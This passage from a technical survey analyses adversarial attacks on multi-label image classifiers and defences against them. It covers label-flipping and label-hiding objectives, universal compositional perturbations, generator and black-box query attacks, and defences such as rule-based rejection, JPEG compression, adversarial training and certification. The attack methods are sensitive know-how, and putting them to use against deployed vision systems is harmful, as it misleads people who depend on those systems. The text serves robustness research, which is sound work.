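The SAE penalty did best in every column, but an attack with a budget of 1 still ruined the classifier. Penalising each label's gradient separately gave much of the improvement, so some of the benefit comes from smaller gradients rather than weaker coupling.

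Yang and colleagues measured how the penalty affects accuracy, using a linear classifier on Creepware, a dataset of apps used for spying. As the penalty grew, micro-F1 under attack rose from 0.34 to 0.53, while micro-F1 on clean data fell from 0.76 to 0.70. Macro-F1, which gives each label equal weight however rare it is, fell much further on clean data, from 0.66 to 0.46, so rare labels probably lost the most accuracy. The average absolute cosine between the weight vectors fell from 0.23 to 0.12, or from about 0.18 to 0.06 if we exclude each of the 16 labels paired with itself. The trade-off between robustness and clean accuracy matches the theory, although an image classifier might lose more or less accuracy.

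The nuclear norm results are harder to fit into the theory. On VOC 2012, the strongest nuclear norm penalty lowered the average number of flipped labels from 10.8 to 4.9. The bound in the earlier paper by Yang and colleagues favours low rank, but low rank forces weight vectors to point in similar directions. If the vectors for 20 labels lie in only five dimensions, the typical cosine between two of them has an absolute value of at least 0.4, which should raise C. The penalty may help because it also makes the weights smaller.

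### Spending a small budget well

The simplest way to flip many labels is to attack them all at once with a summed cross-entropy loss. As in an earlier example, this can waste a small budget on labels that end up just short of their thresholds. Van Thiel tested two remedies, both under an L-infinity budget on a scale of 0 to 1.

SLAM mixes cross-entropy with a loss that is linear in each label's probability. The linear part gives a label the most weight at its threshold, where the sigmoid is steepest, and very little weight far from it. SLAM uses more of the linear loss when the expected number of flips is small. CLASS keeps cross-entropy but attacks only labels with probabilities close to 0.5. Van Thiel found that the best number of labels to target was about 1.7 times the number that flipped.

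The table shows the average number of flipped labels over 100 pictures. ASL is the convolutional classifier trained with the asymmetric loss.

| Classifier and dataset | Labels | Budget | All labels, cross-entropy | SLAM | CLASS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASL, MS-COCO | 80 | 0.001 | 4.3 | 7.0 | 10.0 |
| ASL, MS-COCO | 80 | 0.006 | 41.7 | 43.2 | 44.1 |
| Query2Label, MS-COCO | 80 | 0.006 | 9.2 | 11.2 | 9.4 |
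| Query2Label, MS-COCO | 80 | 0.024 | 29.1 | 32.1 | 30.9 |
| ASL, NUS-WIDE | 81 | 0.014 | 28.3 | 31.5 | 22.3 |
| Query2Label, NUS-WIDE | 81 | 0.011 | 7.1 | 11.5 | 8.8 |
| ASL, VOC 2007 | 20 | 0.0041 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.3 |

The number of labels flipped depended more on the classifier than on the attack. At a budget of 0.006, about one and a half brightness levels out of 255, the plain attack flipped more than half of ASL's 80 MS-COCO labels but only nine of Query2Label's. At 0.031, it flipped an average of 79.8 of ASL's labels.

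CLASS more than doubled the number of flips at the smallest budget. Attacking a random subset of labels barely helped, raising the number of flips from 4.3 to 4.5, so the benefit came from picking the right labels. CLASS did worse than the plain attack on the ASL classifier for NUS-WIDE, where a label's probability was only weakly related to how easily the attack could turn it on.

Van Thiel also tested whether it helps to target labels whose probabilities change together. To find these labels, he attacked each label separately and recorded how the probabilities of the others changed. For Query2Label on MS-COCO, the result closely resembled the table of labels that occur together in the training data, which supports the idea that classifiers learn correlations an attacker can use. Giving these links a small weight in CLASS raised the number of flips at a budget of 0.024 from 30.9 to 33.7,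 but it brought no clear benefit for the other four classifiers.

A larger perturbation budget did not always produce more flips. On the ASL classifier for NUS-WIDE, the plain attack flipped 69.2 labels at a budget of 0.086 but only 65.0 at 0.144. Any perturbation allowed at the smaller budget is also allowed at the larger one, so the maximum number of flips cannot fall as the budget grows, and the attack must have missed better perturbations at 0.144.

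### Hiding every label

Other attacks try to hide every label, a goal that Liu and colleagues credit to a 2021 study by Zhou and colleagues. Such an attack succeeds when every label scores below its threshold, so the classifier returns no labels. JMA achieved this for every NUS-WIDE image in its test.

Su and colleagues attacked 1,000 correctly classified pictures per dataset and measured the share of true labels whose scores ended below 0.5. With their own attack, this share was 99.8% on VOC 2012 and 99.5% on MS-COCO, so very few pictures can have kept any of their true labels. This measure doesn't include other labels that the attack may have turned on, which would also count as a failure to hide everything.

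### Pushing the true labels out of the top k

Some systems return the k highest-scoring labels, whatever their scores. Lowering every score equally would hide all the labels from a threshold but leave this list unchanged. The untargeted version of TkML-AP, the 2021 attack by Hu and colleagues, therefore works on the ranking. As Sun, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *When Measures are Unreliable*, restate it, the condition is

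max_(y in Y) f_y(x + r) < f_[k+1](x + r)

where Y is the set of true labels and f_[k+1] is the score in place k + 1. The highest-ranked true label must fall below that place.

Su and colleagues combine this condition with a requirement that the true labels score below 0.5. They also let the attack leave a label unflipped if it is too hard to flip. In one picture, weighting all labels equally left "person" at 0.62 and "motorbike" at 0.55, and only "boat" fell below 0.5. Reducing the weight on "person" to a tenth raised "person" to 0.87 but brought both "motorbike" and "boat" below 0.5. Their method adjusts these weights automatically during the attack, lowering the weight of any condition that is far from being met.

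The table gives the percentage of pictures on which each attack succeeded.

| Attack | VOC 2012, k = 3 | VOC 2012, k = 10 | MS-COCO, k = 3 | MS-COCO, k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ML-CW | 19.8% | 15.2% | 25.0% | 20.6% |
| PGD | 85.2% | 85.0% | 90.4% | 87.7% |
| TkML-AP | 95.5% | 87.9% | 99.8% | 99.5% |
| Su and colleagues | 97.1% | 91.4% | 99.9% | 99.9% |

A larger k makes the task harder, particularly on VOC, where ten of the 20 labels have to score higher than the true ones. The advantage over TkML-AP is small on these two datasets. ML-CW does surprisingly poorly given that it reliably turned off "person" in earlier tests, so its settings may not have suited this task.

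Su and colleagues describe the success rate as the share of complete successes, but their printed formula would also count many partial ones. Their numbers fit the description better, because their measure that gives partial credit is higher than the success rate in almost every row, which could not happen under the printed formula.

A targeted version has to fill the top k with chosen labels, and its success depends on which labels are chosen. For k = 3 on VOC 2012, the attack by Su and colleagues succeeded on 94.0% of images when the chosen labels were the highest-scoring wrong ones, 81.7% when they were random, and 60.6% when they were the lowest-scoring ones. The budget was also smaller than in the untargeted test.

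If an attack removes every true label, the victim may notice that the classifier has suddenly become useless. Sun and colleagues designed an attack that pushes only chosen labels out of the top k and moves other true labels up to fill their places. When they used it to remove person-related labels from the top three on MS-COCO, the share of correct labels among the top three fell by 0.11, compared with 0.45 for TkML-AP, and the perturbation was smaller. The attack only works if the picture has enough other true labels. The tests used pictures with more than k true labels, and the results for k = 10 are consistent with a sample of only 82 pictures.

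### Showing as many labels as possible

Liu and colleagues studied the opposite goal, making the classifier report as many labels as possible. Each of their nine attacks was designed to turn on every label, and they counted how often the classifier reported at least a given number of labels. The table shows the results on the two larger datasets; those on VOC appear earlier. SLIDE is a version of PGD that changes only a small part of the image at each step.

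| Attack | ML-GCN, NUS-WIDE: 65 or more | All 81 | ML-GCN, MS-COCO: 65 or more | All 80 | Inception, NUS-WIDE: 65 or more | Inception, MS-COCO: 65 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIM (repeated FGSM) | 13.9% | 0% | 96.3% | 63.2% | 4.2% | 88.2% |
| PGD | 9.8% | 0% | 98.8% | 68.3% | 2.0% | 88.1% |
| SLIDE | 0.1% | 0% | 70.2% | 10.6% | 0% | 54.2% |
| MI-FGSM | 99.5% | 83.2% | 100% | 100% | 24.5% | 99.6% |
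| ML-CW | 100% | 99.2% | 100% | 99.8% | 100% | 100% |

FGSM, FGM, ML-DP and MLA-LP never reached 65 labels. ML-CW and MI-FGSM did best, but both could make larger changes than PGD, so the table doesn't show which attack is most efficient.

No attack turned on all the labels of either Inception classifier, even though ML-CW always reached 65. A single label that never crosses its threshold is enough to prevent an attack from turning on all of them. Smaller numbers of labels were unusually easy to reach on the MS-COCO Inception classifier, where even one FGSM step produced nine or more labels in 47% of pictures. This classifier got nearly seven labels wrong per clean picture, more than if it had marked every label absent, so many of its absent labels were probably close to their thresholds.

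### Why adding and removing labels differ

An average MS-COCO image has about three labels present and 77 absent, so an attacker needs about three flips to hide every present label and about 77 to add every absent one. The difference in effort is smaller than the flip counts imply, because coupling between labels helps an attacker who moves many of them in the same direction.

Suppose every logit is 3 away from its threshold and every gradient has length 1. The table gives the shortest perturbation for three goals, first with orthogonal gradients and then with a cosine of 0.1 between every pair of gradients.

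| Goal | Flips | Length, uncoupled | Length, cosine 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide all labels | 3 | 5.2 | 4.7 |
| Show all labels | 77 | 26.3 | 9.0 |
| Flip all labels | 80 | 26.8 | 13.6 |

Even this weak coupling reduces the perturbation needed to turn on all labels by about two thirds. It helps less with flipping every label, because the attacker has to lower the scores of three labels while the other 77 raise them. This may partly explain why ML-CW could turn on all 20 VOC labels of ML-GCN almost every time, while attempts to flip all 20 on other classifiers often failed.

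Real labels also start at different distances from their thresholds. Van Thiel found that ASL and Query2Label were more confident about present labels than about absent ones, probably because both train with a loss that emphasises present labels. An attacker who wants to hide every label in the picture has to overcome that confidence each time, whereas one who wants to add a few labels can pick those closest to their thresholds.

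The absent labels closest to their thresholds tend to be common ones. In all four combinations of classifier and dataset that van Thiel examined, absent labels that were more frequent in the training data got higher probabilities (correlations of 0.53 to 0.72). In three of the four, labels with higher probabilities were also easier to turn on (correlations of 0.72 to 0.76). Rare labels are therefore probably the last to turn on, which may be why the attacks on the Inception classifiers turned on 65 labels but never all of them.

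## Perturbations that work on many images or unknown models

JMA, GMLA and similar attacks use the classifier's gradients to compute a separate perturbation for each picture. An attacker can avoid this repeated work with a universal perturbation, a single pattern computed in advance that works on most pictures. Black-box attackers must use a substitute model or query the real one. With universal and black-box attacks, it is harder to change some labels while keeping others.

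### A separate pattern for every set of labels

An attacker who only wants to cause errors can use one universal pattern. Hu and colleagues trained such a pattern to replace the top k labels on many pictures. Choosing the new labels requires a different pattern for each target set, each with its own run through the training pictures. With n labels there are 2^n possible target sets, so 25 labels give about 33.6 million sets, of which 53,130 contain exactly five labels.

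The count of 2^n patterns for n labels assumes that the attacker only removes labels. A universal pattern has to work on pictures with or without a given label, such as "night", so the attacker could force each label on, force it off or leave it unchanged, which gives 3^n patterns. Mahmood and Elhamifar have only 2^n because they attack only pictures that contain all the target labels, and turn those labels off.

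They call the direct method the oracle. For a target set A, it trains a pattern u_A within the budget to maximise

Σ_(k in A) H_k(u_A) − γ Σ_(q not in A) R_q(u_A)

H_k is the average cross-entropy loss on target label k over the training images. R_q is the average penalty for flipping protected label q. The method works well, but running it 33.6 million times is infeasible.

### One vector per label

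The compositional multi-label universal attack (CMLU) of Mahmood and Elhamifar trains only n vectors, one per label, and adds up the ones the attacker needs:

u_A = Σ_(i in A) u_i

Each vector has to fit the budget, and any two vectors should be at right angles. The attack clips the sum at any pixel where it exceeds the budget.

Vectors trained separately do not add up this way. To find out when vectors would, Mahmood and Elhamifar put the sum into the oracle's objective for all 2^n label sets at once and regrouped the terms by label. Label k belongs to half of the sets, each time with a different selection of other labels. Its vector u_k therefore has to turn off label k whatever other vectors the attacker adds, without flipping labels whose vectors are absent.

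Training samples the selections because it cannot cover them all. For each label, it picks a random number of other vectors, multiplies each by a weight λ_j, adds them to u_k and adjusts u_k to improve the result. One version of CMLU searches for the weights that most weaken the attack, and the other draws them at random between 0 and 1.

The points u_k + Σ λ_j u_j, with nonnegative weights λ_j, form a cone with its tip at u_k. Training is meant to make every point in the sampled part of that cone turn off label k. The sum u_car + u_person lies in the cone for "car", since it is u_car plus one unit of u_person, and likewise in the cone for "person". If training has succeeded for both cones, the sum turns off both labels. Adding a third vector gives a point that lies in all three cones.

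With random weights, training the whole set of vectors takes about as much computation as training the oracle for each label alone. For 25 labels, the attacker trains 25 vectors and can attack any of the 53,130 five-label sets by adding five of them. Searching for the worst weights instead multiplies the training computation by the number of search steps.

### Results by number of target labels

Mahmood and Elhamifar tested 25 labels from NUS-WIDE, 40 from MS-COCO and 100 from OpenImages, with an L-infinity budget of 0.05 on a scale of 0 to 1. The table gives the success rate on OpenImages with an ASL classifier. Weighted addition trains a separate weight for each vector in each target set. NAG is a generator network that takes the target labels as input.

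| Method | 1 target | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | Protected flipped, 1 target | Protected flipped, 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 97.6% | 97.9% | 95.7% | 96.3% | 96.8% | 0.64% | 1.47% |
| Simple addition | 97.6% | 29.6% | 0.4% | 0% | 0% | 0.64% | – |
| Weighted addition | 97.6% | 49.4% | 13.4% | 0% | 0% | 0.64% | – |
| NAG | 95.9% | 92.1% | 89.7% | 79.9% | 84.2% | 0.81% | 1.84% |
| CMLU, worst weights | 92.2% | 66.7% | 39.4% | 39.9% | 32.3% | 0.72% | 0.77% |
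| CMLU, random weights | 97.3% | 95.8% | 95.2% | 94.8% | 95.2% | 0.72% | 1.67% |

CMLU with random weights stayed within about two percentage points of the oracle at every size, while simple addition failed almost completely at five targets. Training against the worst weights did much worse, perhaps because each vector must then work in combinations that the attacker would never use.

Clipping may partly explain why simple addition fails. If every vector changes each pixel value by the full budget, up or down at random, the clipped sum of two vectors moves only half as far along each vector as that vector would alone. The fraction falls to 0.38 with five vectors and 0.18 with 20. Separately trained vectors also work against each other, because the vector that turns off "car" is trained to keep "person" on. Mahmood and Elhamifar mapped the combinations of two such vectors and found no clear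 region where both labels turned off, so weighting the vectors differently could not have fixed the problem.

Results on the two smaller datasets followed the same pattern for one to five targets. With five targets on NUS-WIDE, simple addition never succeeded against either ASL or ML-Decoder. CMLU had larger side effects than the oracle for a single target. With ASL on NUS-WIDE, it affected 8.0% of protected labels, compared with 6.2% for the oracle. With five targets, the two were about equal, at 7.9% and 8.1%.

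We can learn little from these averages about the other objects in the picture, because most protected labels are absent. If an attack on one of the 2.9 labels in an average MS-COCO picture also hid the other 1.9, it would flip only 2.4% of the 79 protected labels, or 4.9% if the rate covers only the 40 labels in the experiment. On MS-COCO with ASL, the oracle's rate was 6.5% and CMLU's was 8.9%, so both attacks could have hidden many of the other objects. A separate flip rate for the labels that were present would show whether they did.

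A universal pattern also needs a larger budget. On NUS-WIDE with one target, cutting the budget from 0.05 to 0.01 lowered the oracle's success rate from 98.9% to 63.5% and CMLU's from 97.6% to 38.5%. GMLA flipped its target nearly every time at 0.01, although on a longer label list. At 0.05, the perturbed images scored 0.66 to 0.67 on structural similarity (identical images score 1), so a person might well notice the pattern.

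### Can perturbations add up when labels are correlated?

The labels may not be independent even if the vectors are at right angles, as CMLU assumes. The effect of the "night" vector on "rain" depends on its angle to the gradient of "rain", not to the "rain" vector.

Suppose a picture has the labels "night" and "rain", their gradients have length 1 and a cosine of 0.8, and the attacker chooses two unit vectors at right angles, placed symmetrically around the gradients. The "night" vector then lowers the "night" logit by 0.89 and the "rain" logit by 0.45. If the attacker wants to remove both labels, the sum of the two vectors has length 1.41 and lowers each logit by 1.34, and no perturbation of that length can lower both by more. But if "rain" is a protected label, the "night" vector still lowers its logit half as much as the target's.

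The "night" vector must be perpendicular to the gradient of "rain" to leave the "rain" logit unchanged, and the "rain" vector must likewise be perpendicular to the gradient of "night". Within the plane of the two gradients, these vectors have a cosine of −0.8. The attacker can make them perpendicular to each other by adding components that change neither logit, but this makes each vector about a third longer. Additive vectors are therefore still possible when the gradients are strongly coupled, but they use more of the perturbation budget.

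In practice, CMLU's protection comes from the penalty in its training loss. The published pseudocode has no step that enforces right angles, and with so many pixel values, random directions are nearly at right angles to each other anyway.

Additivity seems to make it harder to reduce side effects without losing success. Doubling the weight on protected labels for a single NUS-WIDE target lowered the oracle's side effects from 6.5% to 4.4% and its success from 99.1% to 93.1%. CMLU's side effects fell only from 8.3% to 6.6%, while its success fell from 98.5% to 85.5%. Mahmood and Elhamifar attribute the loss of success to correlated labels, because holding those labels fixed produces the opposing gradients they had found when attacking individual images.

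The main tests also favour addition. Every test picture had to contain all the target labels, so the attacker was always turning off a whole set of labels that occur together, and coupling between such labels tends to make this easier. A harder test would remove only the label "car" from pictures of cars on roads and count how often the classifier still predicted "road".

### Taking a pattern to another classifier

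A universal pattern trained on one classifier sometimes works on another. This carry-over between classifiers differs from the carry-over between labels that Yang and colleagues studied. The table gives the success rates that Mahmood and Elhamifar measured.

| Dataset | Trained on | Tested on | Oracle, 1 target | CMLU, 1 target | Oracle, 5 | CMLU, 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NUS-WIDE | ASL | ML-Decoder | 90.1% | 89.9% | 77.3% | 75.4% |
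| NUS-WIDE | ML-Decoder | ASL | 24.6% | 33.5% | 0% | 0% |
| MS-COCO | ASL | ML-Decoder | 34.6% | 42.9% | 5.4% | 6.4% |
| MS-COCO | ML-Decoder | ASL | 64.4% | 64.8% | 19.6% | 21.2% |

One row of the table supports Mahmood and Elhamifar's conclusion that different models often share the same vulnerable regions. In the other three, five-label attacks succeeded on about a fifth of the images or fewer, and the transfer direction that worked better on NUS-WIDE worked worse on MS-COCO. An attacker who knows nothing about the target model would have trouble predicting whether an attack will transfer. The test also doesn't show whether the protected labels stay fixed on the second classifier. GMLA's perturbations also transferred between classifiers, but at ten times their usual perturbation budget.

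### Generators trained on scenes with several objects

A generator is a neural network that takes a picture and outputs a perturbation for it. The attacker trains it once against a substitute classifier, after which it perturbs each new picture in a single pass, without computing more gradients. Earlier attacks trained their generators on pictures of single objects, but two attacks from 2022 use scenes with several objects.

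Aich, Ta and colleagues (2022), in *GAMA*, trained a generator with the help of CLIP, which turns pictures and texts into vectors so that a picture and a matching caption end up close together. Before training, they wrote a prompt such as "a photo depicts car and bicycle" for every pair of labels that occur together in at least one training picture. For each picture, the method then picks the least fitting prompt from a random batch. Let z be the substitute's features for the clean picture, ẑ its features for the perturbed one, and ρ_img and ρ_txt the CLIP vectors for the clean picture and the badly fitting prompt, each with K = 512 numbers. The generator learns to minimise

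cos(z, ẑ) − (1/K) ‖ρ_img − ẑ‖² + (1/K) ( ‖ẑ − ρ_txt‖² + max(0, α − ‖ẑ − z‖) )

This pushes the perturbed features away from the clean features and CLIP's vector for the image, and towards CLIP's vector for the wrong text. In tests with a ResNet152 substitute, each added term made the attack stronger. But the substitute and CLIP were trained separately, so the substitute may not classify features near CLIP's vector for "car and bicycle" as "car". The text vectors may help just because they supply varied directions to push in. Replacing them with random vectors would test this.

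The L-infinity budget was 10 out of 255. The multi-label score appears to measure the overlap between predicted and true labels, and clean VOC pictures scored 81% to 84%. A generator trained against a VGG19 classifier lowered this score to 5.9% on VGG19 and 6.1% on the closely related VGG16, but only to 41% to 53% on four ResNet and DenseNet classifiers. Averaged over substitutes and victims, scores under GAMA were about 13 points lower than under the next best generator on VOC and about 4.5 points lower on MS-COCO. Generators trained on VOC also disrupted object detectors for MS-COCO. With a ResNet152 substitute, the detectors' average precision fell from 0.59 to 0.12.

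Aich, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Local Patch Differences in Multi-Object Scenes for Generative Adversarial Attacks*, use the layout of the scene instead of text. Their LPD-Attack takes a small patch from the perturbed picture's feature map, for instance on a cyclist's head. It makes this patch unlike the clean patch in the same place and similar to clean patches from elsewhere, such as the bicycle's tyre. If s_0 is the similarity to the clean patch in the same place and s_r the similarity to the r-th patch elsewhere, the generator maximises

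−log [ e^(s_0) / ( e^(s_0) + Σ_r e^(s_r) ) ]

A second term increases the overall difference between the clean and perturbed feature maps. The method uses 128 other patches and features from several layers, and it doesn't require object locations. Two patches may belong to the same object, as long as they differ.

On multi-label classifiers, LPD-Attack was hardly better than earlier generators. Trained on VOC and tested on VOC classifiers other than the substitute, it lowered the score from about 83% to 54.4%, while the best earlier generator lowered it to 55.3%. When both training and testing used MS-COCO, the score was 37.0% with LPD-Attack and 37.1% with the best earlier generator. The difference was much larger on ImageNet classifiers, which are single-label. LPD-Attack trained on VOC lowered their accuracy to 45.1%, compared with 69.9% for the best earlier generator.

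Even that lead is doubtful, because the two papers report very different results for the same earlier methods. Both trained the generators GAP and CDA on VOC against ResNet152, with the same budget, and tested them on the same six ImageNet architectures, with nearly identical clean accuracies averaging 73.8%. In the LPD-Attack paper, GAP lowered the average to 73.1% and CDA to 72.3%. In the GAMA paper, GAP lowered it to 50.1% and CDA to 42.2%, which is better than LPD-Attack's own result. The earlier methods evidently depend heavily on how the experimenter trains them, so neither paper's margin is a reliable measure of progress. The multi-label classifiers attacked in both papers are also all convolutional networks, so the results may not carry over to vision-language models that tag pictures.

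Both generators are designed to disrupt every label, so the attacker can't choose which ones to change. They have no term that would, for example, keep "car" on while turning on "night". Aich and colleagues tried one targeted version of LPD-Attack, meant to make a classifier report "person" in every picture. It scored 35.0%, compared with 34.6% and 34.9% for the two earlier generators, even with full access to the model and a budget of 16 out of 255. Because "person" is so common in VOC, some pictures may have needed no change. Aich and colleagues left targeted attacks on unknown models to future work.

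### Searching with the model's outputs alone

Other attackers query the victim model directly instead of using a substitute. The model may return a score for every label or only the predicted labels. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A comprehensive transplanting of black-box adversarial attacks from multi-class to multi-label models*, adapted three attacks that use scores and five that use only labels. They found that success varied with the attacker's goal and attributed this to correlations between labels.

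Evolutionary search suits both kinds of output because it never needs a gradient. *Evolutionary Multilabel Adversarial Examples* (2023) presented a black-box attack of this kind. In differential evolution, the attacker keeps a population of perturbations and forms new ones by combining three of them:

v = a + F · (b − c)

F is a fixed factor. The attacker mixes v with an existing perturbation, queries the model with the result, and keeps whichever works better, the mixture or the existing perturbation. Each trial takes one query, so attacking one image with a population of 50 over 200 generations takes 10,000 queries.

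An attacker who sees only the predicted labels cannot tell whether a query has made progress until a label changes. Kong, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Multilabel Black-Box Adversarial Attacks Only With Predicted Labels*, still hid a single label under this restriction. They compared differential evolution with an adapted boundary attack, which starts from an image that already produces the wanted output and moves it towards the original while keeping that output. Differential evolution needed fewer queries and much smaller perturbations.

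Reza, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *GSBAK*, measured the effect of requiring an attacker to place more than one label in the model's top k. Their attack estimates a gradient from the model's scores. It adds random noise patterns to the picture, queries the model for each, and gives the most weight to noise that raises the scores of all the target labels together. It follows these estimates until the target labels fill the top k, then moves along the decision boundary to find a smaller perturbation.

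The table gives success rates on 100 VOC 2012 pictures with an Inception v3 classifier. The L2 budget of 4 corresponds to an average change of about 2 levels out of 255 per pixel value.

| Target labels | Top 1, 10,000 queries | Top 1, 40,000 | Top 2, 10,000 queries | Top 2, 40,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring wrong labels | 81% | 96% | 40% | 83% |
| Random wrong labels | 41% | 75% | 9% | 53% |
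| Lowest-scoring labels | 15% | 63% | 5% | 53% |

With random target labels and 10,000 queries, the success rate fell from 41% for one label to 9% for two. Square Attack, a search that adds random blocks of noise, did even worse when Reza and colleagues adapted it to this task. When the targets were the two lowest-scoring labels, it succeeded on 3% of images after 40,000 queries.

GSBAK's target set also excludes every true label, so an attacker cannot use it to add "night" and keep "car". Other attacks that use scores could avoid this restriction, because each query returns the scores of all the labels. The queries that estimate one label's gradient can therefore estimate every row of the Jacobian, and the attacker could then solve for target and protected labels as JMA does. But the estimates would be poor. With 1,000 random directions on a 224 × 224 colour picture, an estimated gradient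 has a typical cosine of only 0.08 with the true one, so a step along it has to be about 12 times as long as a step along the true gradient to move the logit equally far. Reza and colleagues reduce this problem by using only smooth, low-frequency noise, which leaves far fewer directions to search.

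## Defences and what they guarantee

Defences with the weakest guarantee only flag images whose predicted labels contradict each other. Preprocessing and adversarial training go further by making known attacks fail more often, but a better attack may still succeed. Only certified defences have a proof that holds for every perturbation up to a stated size.

### Rejecting impossible combinations of labels

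Melacci, Ciravegna and colleagues (2020), in *Domain Knowledge Alleviates Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Label Classifiers*, turn known relations between labels into a penalty. Their example has four labels ("cat", "animal", "motorbike" and "vehicle") and four rules. Every cat is an animal, every motorbike is a vehicle, no vehicle is an animal, and every picture has at least one of the four labels. Each rule becomes a number between 0 and 1, computed from the predicted probabilities. The first three are

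p_cat · (1 − p_animal), p_motorbike · (1 − p_vehicle), p_vehicle · p_animal

and the fourth is the product of 1 − p over all four labels. The total penalty φ is a weighted sum of these numbers.

The defence uses φ twice. During training, the classifier minimises its usual loss plus λφ, including on pictures without labels. Melacci and colleagues note that this adds information only if some labels are missing, because complete labels already contain the relations. At test time, the classifier rejects any picture whose φ exceeds a threshold τ.

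Suppose a classifier gives a picture of a motorbike probabilities of 0.95 for "motorbike" and "vehicle" and 0.05 for "cat" and "animal". With all weights set to 1, φ is 0.14. If an attacker raises only "cat" to 0.9, φ rises to 0.95. Raising "animal" to 0.9 as well increases φ to 0.99, because the picture is now labelled as both a vehicle and an animal. To return φ to its original value, the attacker must also turn off "motorbike" and "vehicle", so the rules force an attack on one label to change all four.

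Melacci and colleagues found that rules relating labels, such as "a cat is an animal", help to detect adversarial images, particularly when the attacker doesn't know the rules, even though training uses no adversarial images. They also built an attack whose objective takes the rules into account. It evaded detection but needed a larger perturbation. They leave open how hard it would be for an attacker to infer the rules in practice, but it can't be very hard when the rules are common knowledge, as in this example.

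This knowledge can greatly affect detection. In Mahmood and Elhamifar's VOC tests, a check against the whole label graph would have caught about 72% of the MLA-U attacks on ML-GCN, but none of the MLA-C attacks that used the expanded target list.

The penalty also becomes less informative when probabilities are near the decision threshold. If "cat" and "animal" both have a probability of 0.51, the output is consistent and the first rule adds 0.25 to the penalty. If "animal" drops to 0.49, the output is contradictory, but the rule adds only 0.26. A defender who sets τ low enough to catch the second case will also reject many uncertain predictions on clean images.

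*Multi-concept adversarial attacks* (2021) objects that the rejection rules require a super-class, such as "animal" for "cat". This seems to overstate the requirement, because the method accepts any logical formula, and "not both day and night" needs no super-class. A more serious limitation is that many attacks break no rule. For example, if an attacker turns off "sunny" and "day" and turns on "rainy" and "night", the new labels still describe a possible scene.

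A defender could instead watch for a drop in accuracy, for example in the share of the top k predicted labels that are correct. But this requires images with known true labels, and the top-k attack of Sun and colleagues largely preserves such scores.

### JPEG compression

Song and colleagues noticed that saving attacked pictures as JPEG files undid part of the attack. They compared JPEG files with lossless PNGs for the ML-CW and Rank II attacks that removed "person" or added "sheep". Predictions for the JPEGs overlapped more with those for the original pictures. Song and colleagues show this in histograms but give no success rates, and they warn that compression doesn't always work, especially against larger perturbations. Compression is appealing because it requires no retraining and the defender doesn't have to guess which labels the attacker has chosen.

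ML-CW is easy for this defence to counter because it leaves the scores of its target labels close to their thresholds. Rank II pushes "person" much further past the threshold, but compression moved its predictions back too, so the effect isn't limited to weak attacks.

JPEG describes each block of 8 × 8 pixels as a sum of wave patterns, divides the strength of each pattern by a fixed step and rounds the result. Suppose a pattern has a strength of 50 and the step is 16. JPEG rounds 50/16 to 3, which decodes to 48. A perturbation that raises the strength to 54 disappears, because 54/16 also rounds to 3. But if a perturbation raises the strength to 57, the result rounds to 4 and decodes to 64, so a change of 7 becomes a change of 16. An attacker who knows the step can put the perturbation into patterns close to a rounding boundary, where compression makes it stronger.

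Rounding obstructs gradient attacks because its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Attackers usually get around this by running the real compression when computing the prediction and ignoring the rounding when computing the gradient. The same method works for many other kinds of preprocessing, and an attacker who searches with queries doesn't need a gradient. Song and colleagues computed their perturbations before compressing the images, so they did not test an attacker who expects the compression.

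### Adversarial training

Adversarial training attacks the classifier while it is learning. For each batch of training pictures, an inner attack looks for the worst perturbation r, and the trainer then adjusts the weights θ to lower the loss on the perturbed pictures:

minimise over θ the average of [ the maximum, over ‖r‖ ≤ ε, of Σ_i ℓ_i(x + r, y_i; θ) ]

In a single-label classifier, the inner attack only has to push the image away from its one true class. With several labels, the designer has to decide which errors count as the worst. The formula maximises the total loss, which is the simplest choice but does not necessarily maximise the number of wrong labels.

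In the street photograph, a perturbation of length 1.2 aimed at "car" alone turns that label off. An inner attack on the summed cross-entropy, with a slightly larger budget of 1.25, also raises the scores of "night" and "rain". This increases the total loss but leaves "car" on, with a score of about +0.08. This matters little here, because training on a picture in which "car" is nearly off still teaches the classifier to raise that label's score. But with 80 labels, the attack can spread the budget much more thinly, as it did in van Thiel's test on all the MS-COCO labels.

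The trainer could aim the inner attack at the label closest to its threshold, at random sets of labels, or at the largest set that a greedy search can flip. These options require very different amounts of compute. Ten PGD steps per update already make training take about 11 times as much compute, and running a separate attack for each of 20 labels would multiply the compute used by the attack by 20.

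The trainer doesn't have to copy an attacker's choice of protected labels, because a classifier that gets every label right for every perturbation within the budget also withstands every targeted attack within that budget. However, training covers only the perturbations that the inner attack finds.

*MultiGuard* (Jia, Qu and Gong, 2022) credits Wu and colleagues with applying adversarial training to multi-label classifiers but gives no figures for it. The paper says that this method and the rule-based defence lack provable guarantees and that more advanced attacks often break such defences. Yang and colleagues' transferability penalty has a similar aim but doesn't require running an attack during training. Any improvement measured for adversarial training or the penalty depends on the attack used in the test, just as output codes looked strong until someone attacked them with a suitable loss.

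### Guaranteeing each label or all of them together

A certificate guarantees robustness regardless of which attack is used. The easiest way to get one for a multi-label classifier is to treat each label as a separate yes-or-no problem and apply an existing single-label proof to each. But this can underestimate robustness, because an attacker may be able to change each label alone even though no single perturbation changes them all.

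Suppose a classifier detects "night", "rain" and "car" in a photograph of a car on a rainy night, each with a logit of 1. The gradients have length 1 and the same cosines as before: 0.8 for "night" and "rain", −0.5 for "night" and "car", and −0.4 for "rain" and "car". Removing any one label takes a perturbation of length 1. Removing "night" and "rain" together takes 1.05, because their gradients point in similar directions. Removing "night" and "car" takes 2.00, because lowering one logit raises the other. Removing all three takes 2.03.

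| Budget | Labels guaranteed one by one | Labels that survive the worst attack |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1.00 | 3 | 3 |
| 1.00 to 1.05 | 0 | 2 |
| 1.05 to 2.03 | 0 | 1 |
| Above 2.03 | 0 | 0 |

An attacker with a budget of 1.5 can remove "car" or "night" but not both. A label-by-label guarantee considers the worst perturbation for each label separately, so it cannot guarantee either one. How much this weakens the guarantee depends on how similar the labels' gradients are. If all three gradients were identical, one perturbation of length 1 would remove all the labels, and the two columns would match.

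These lengths assume constant gradients, but a proof about a real network cannot make that assumption. The two certified defences below get their joint guarantees in other ways.

### MultiGuard

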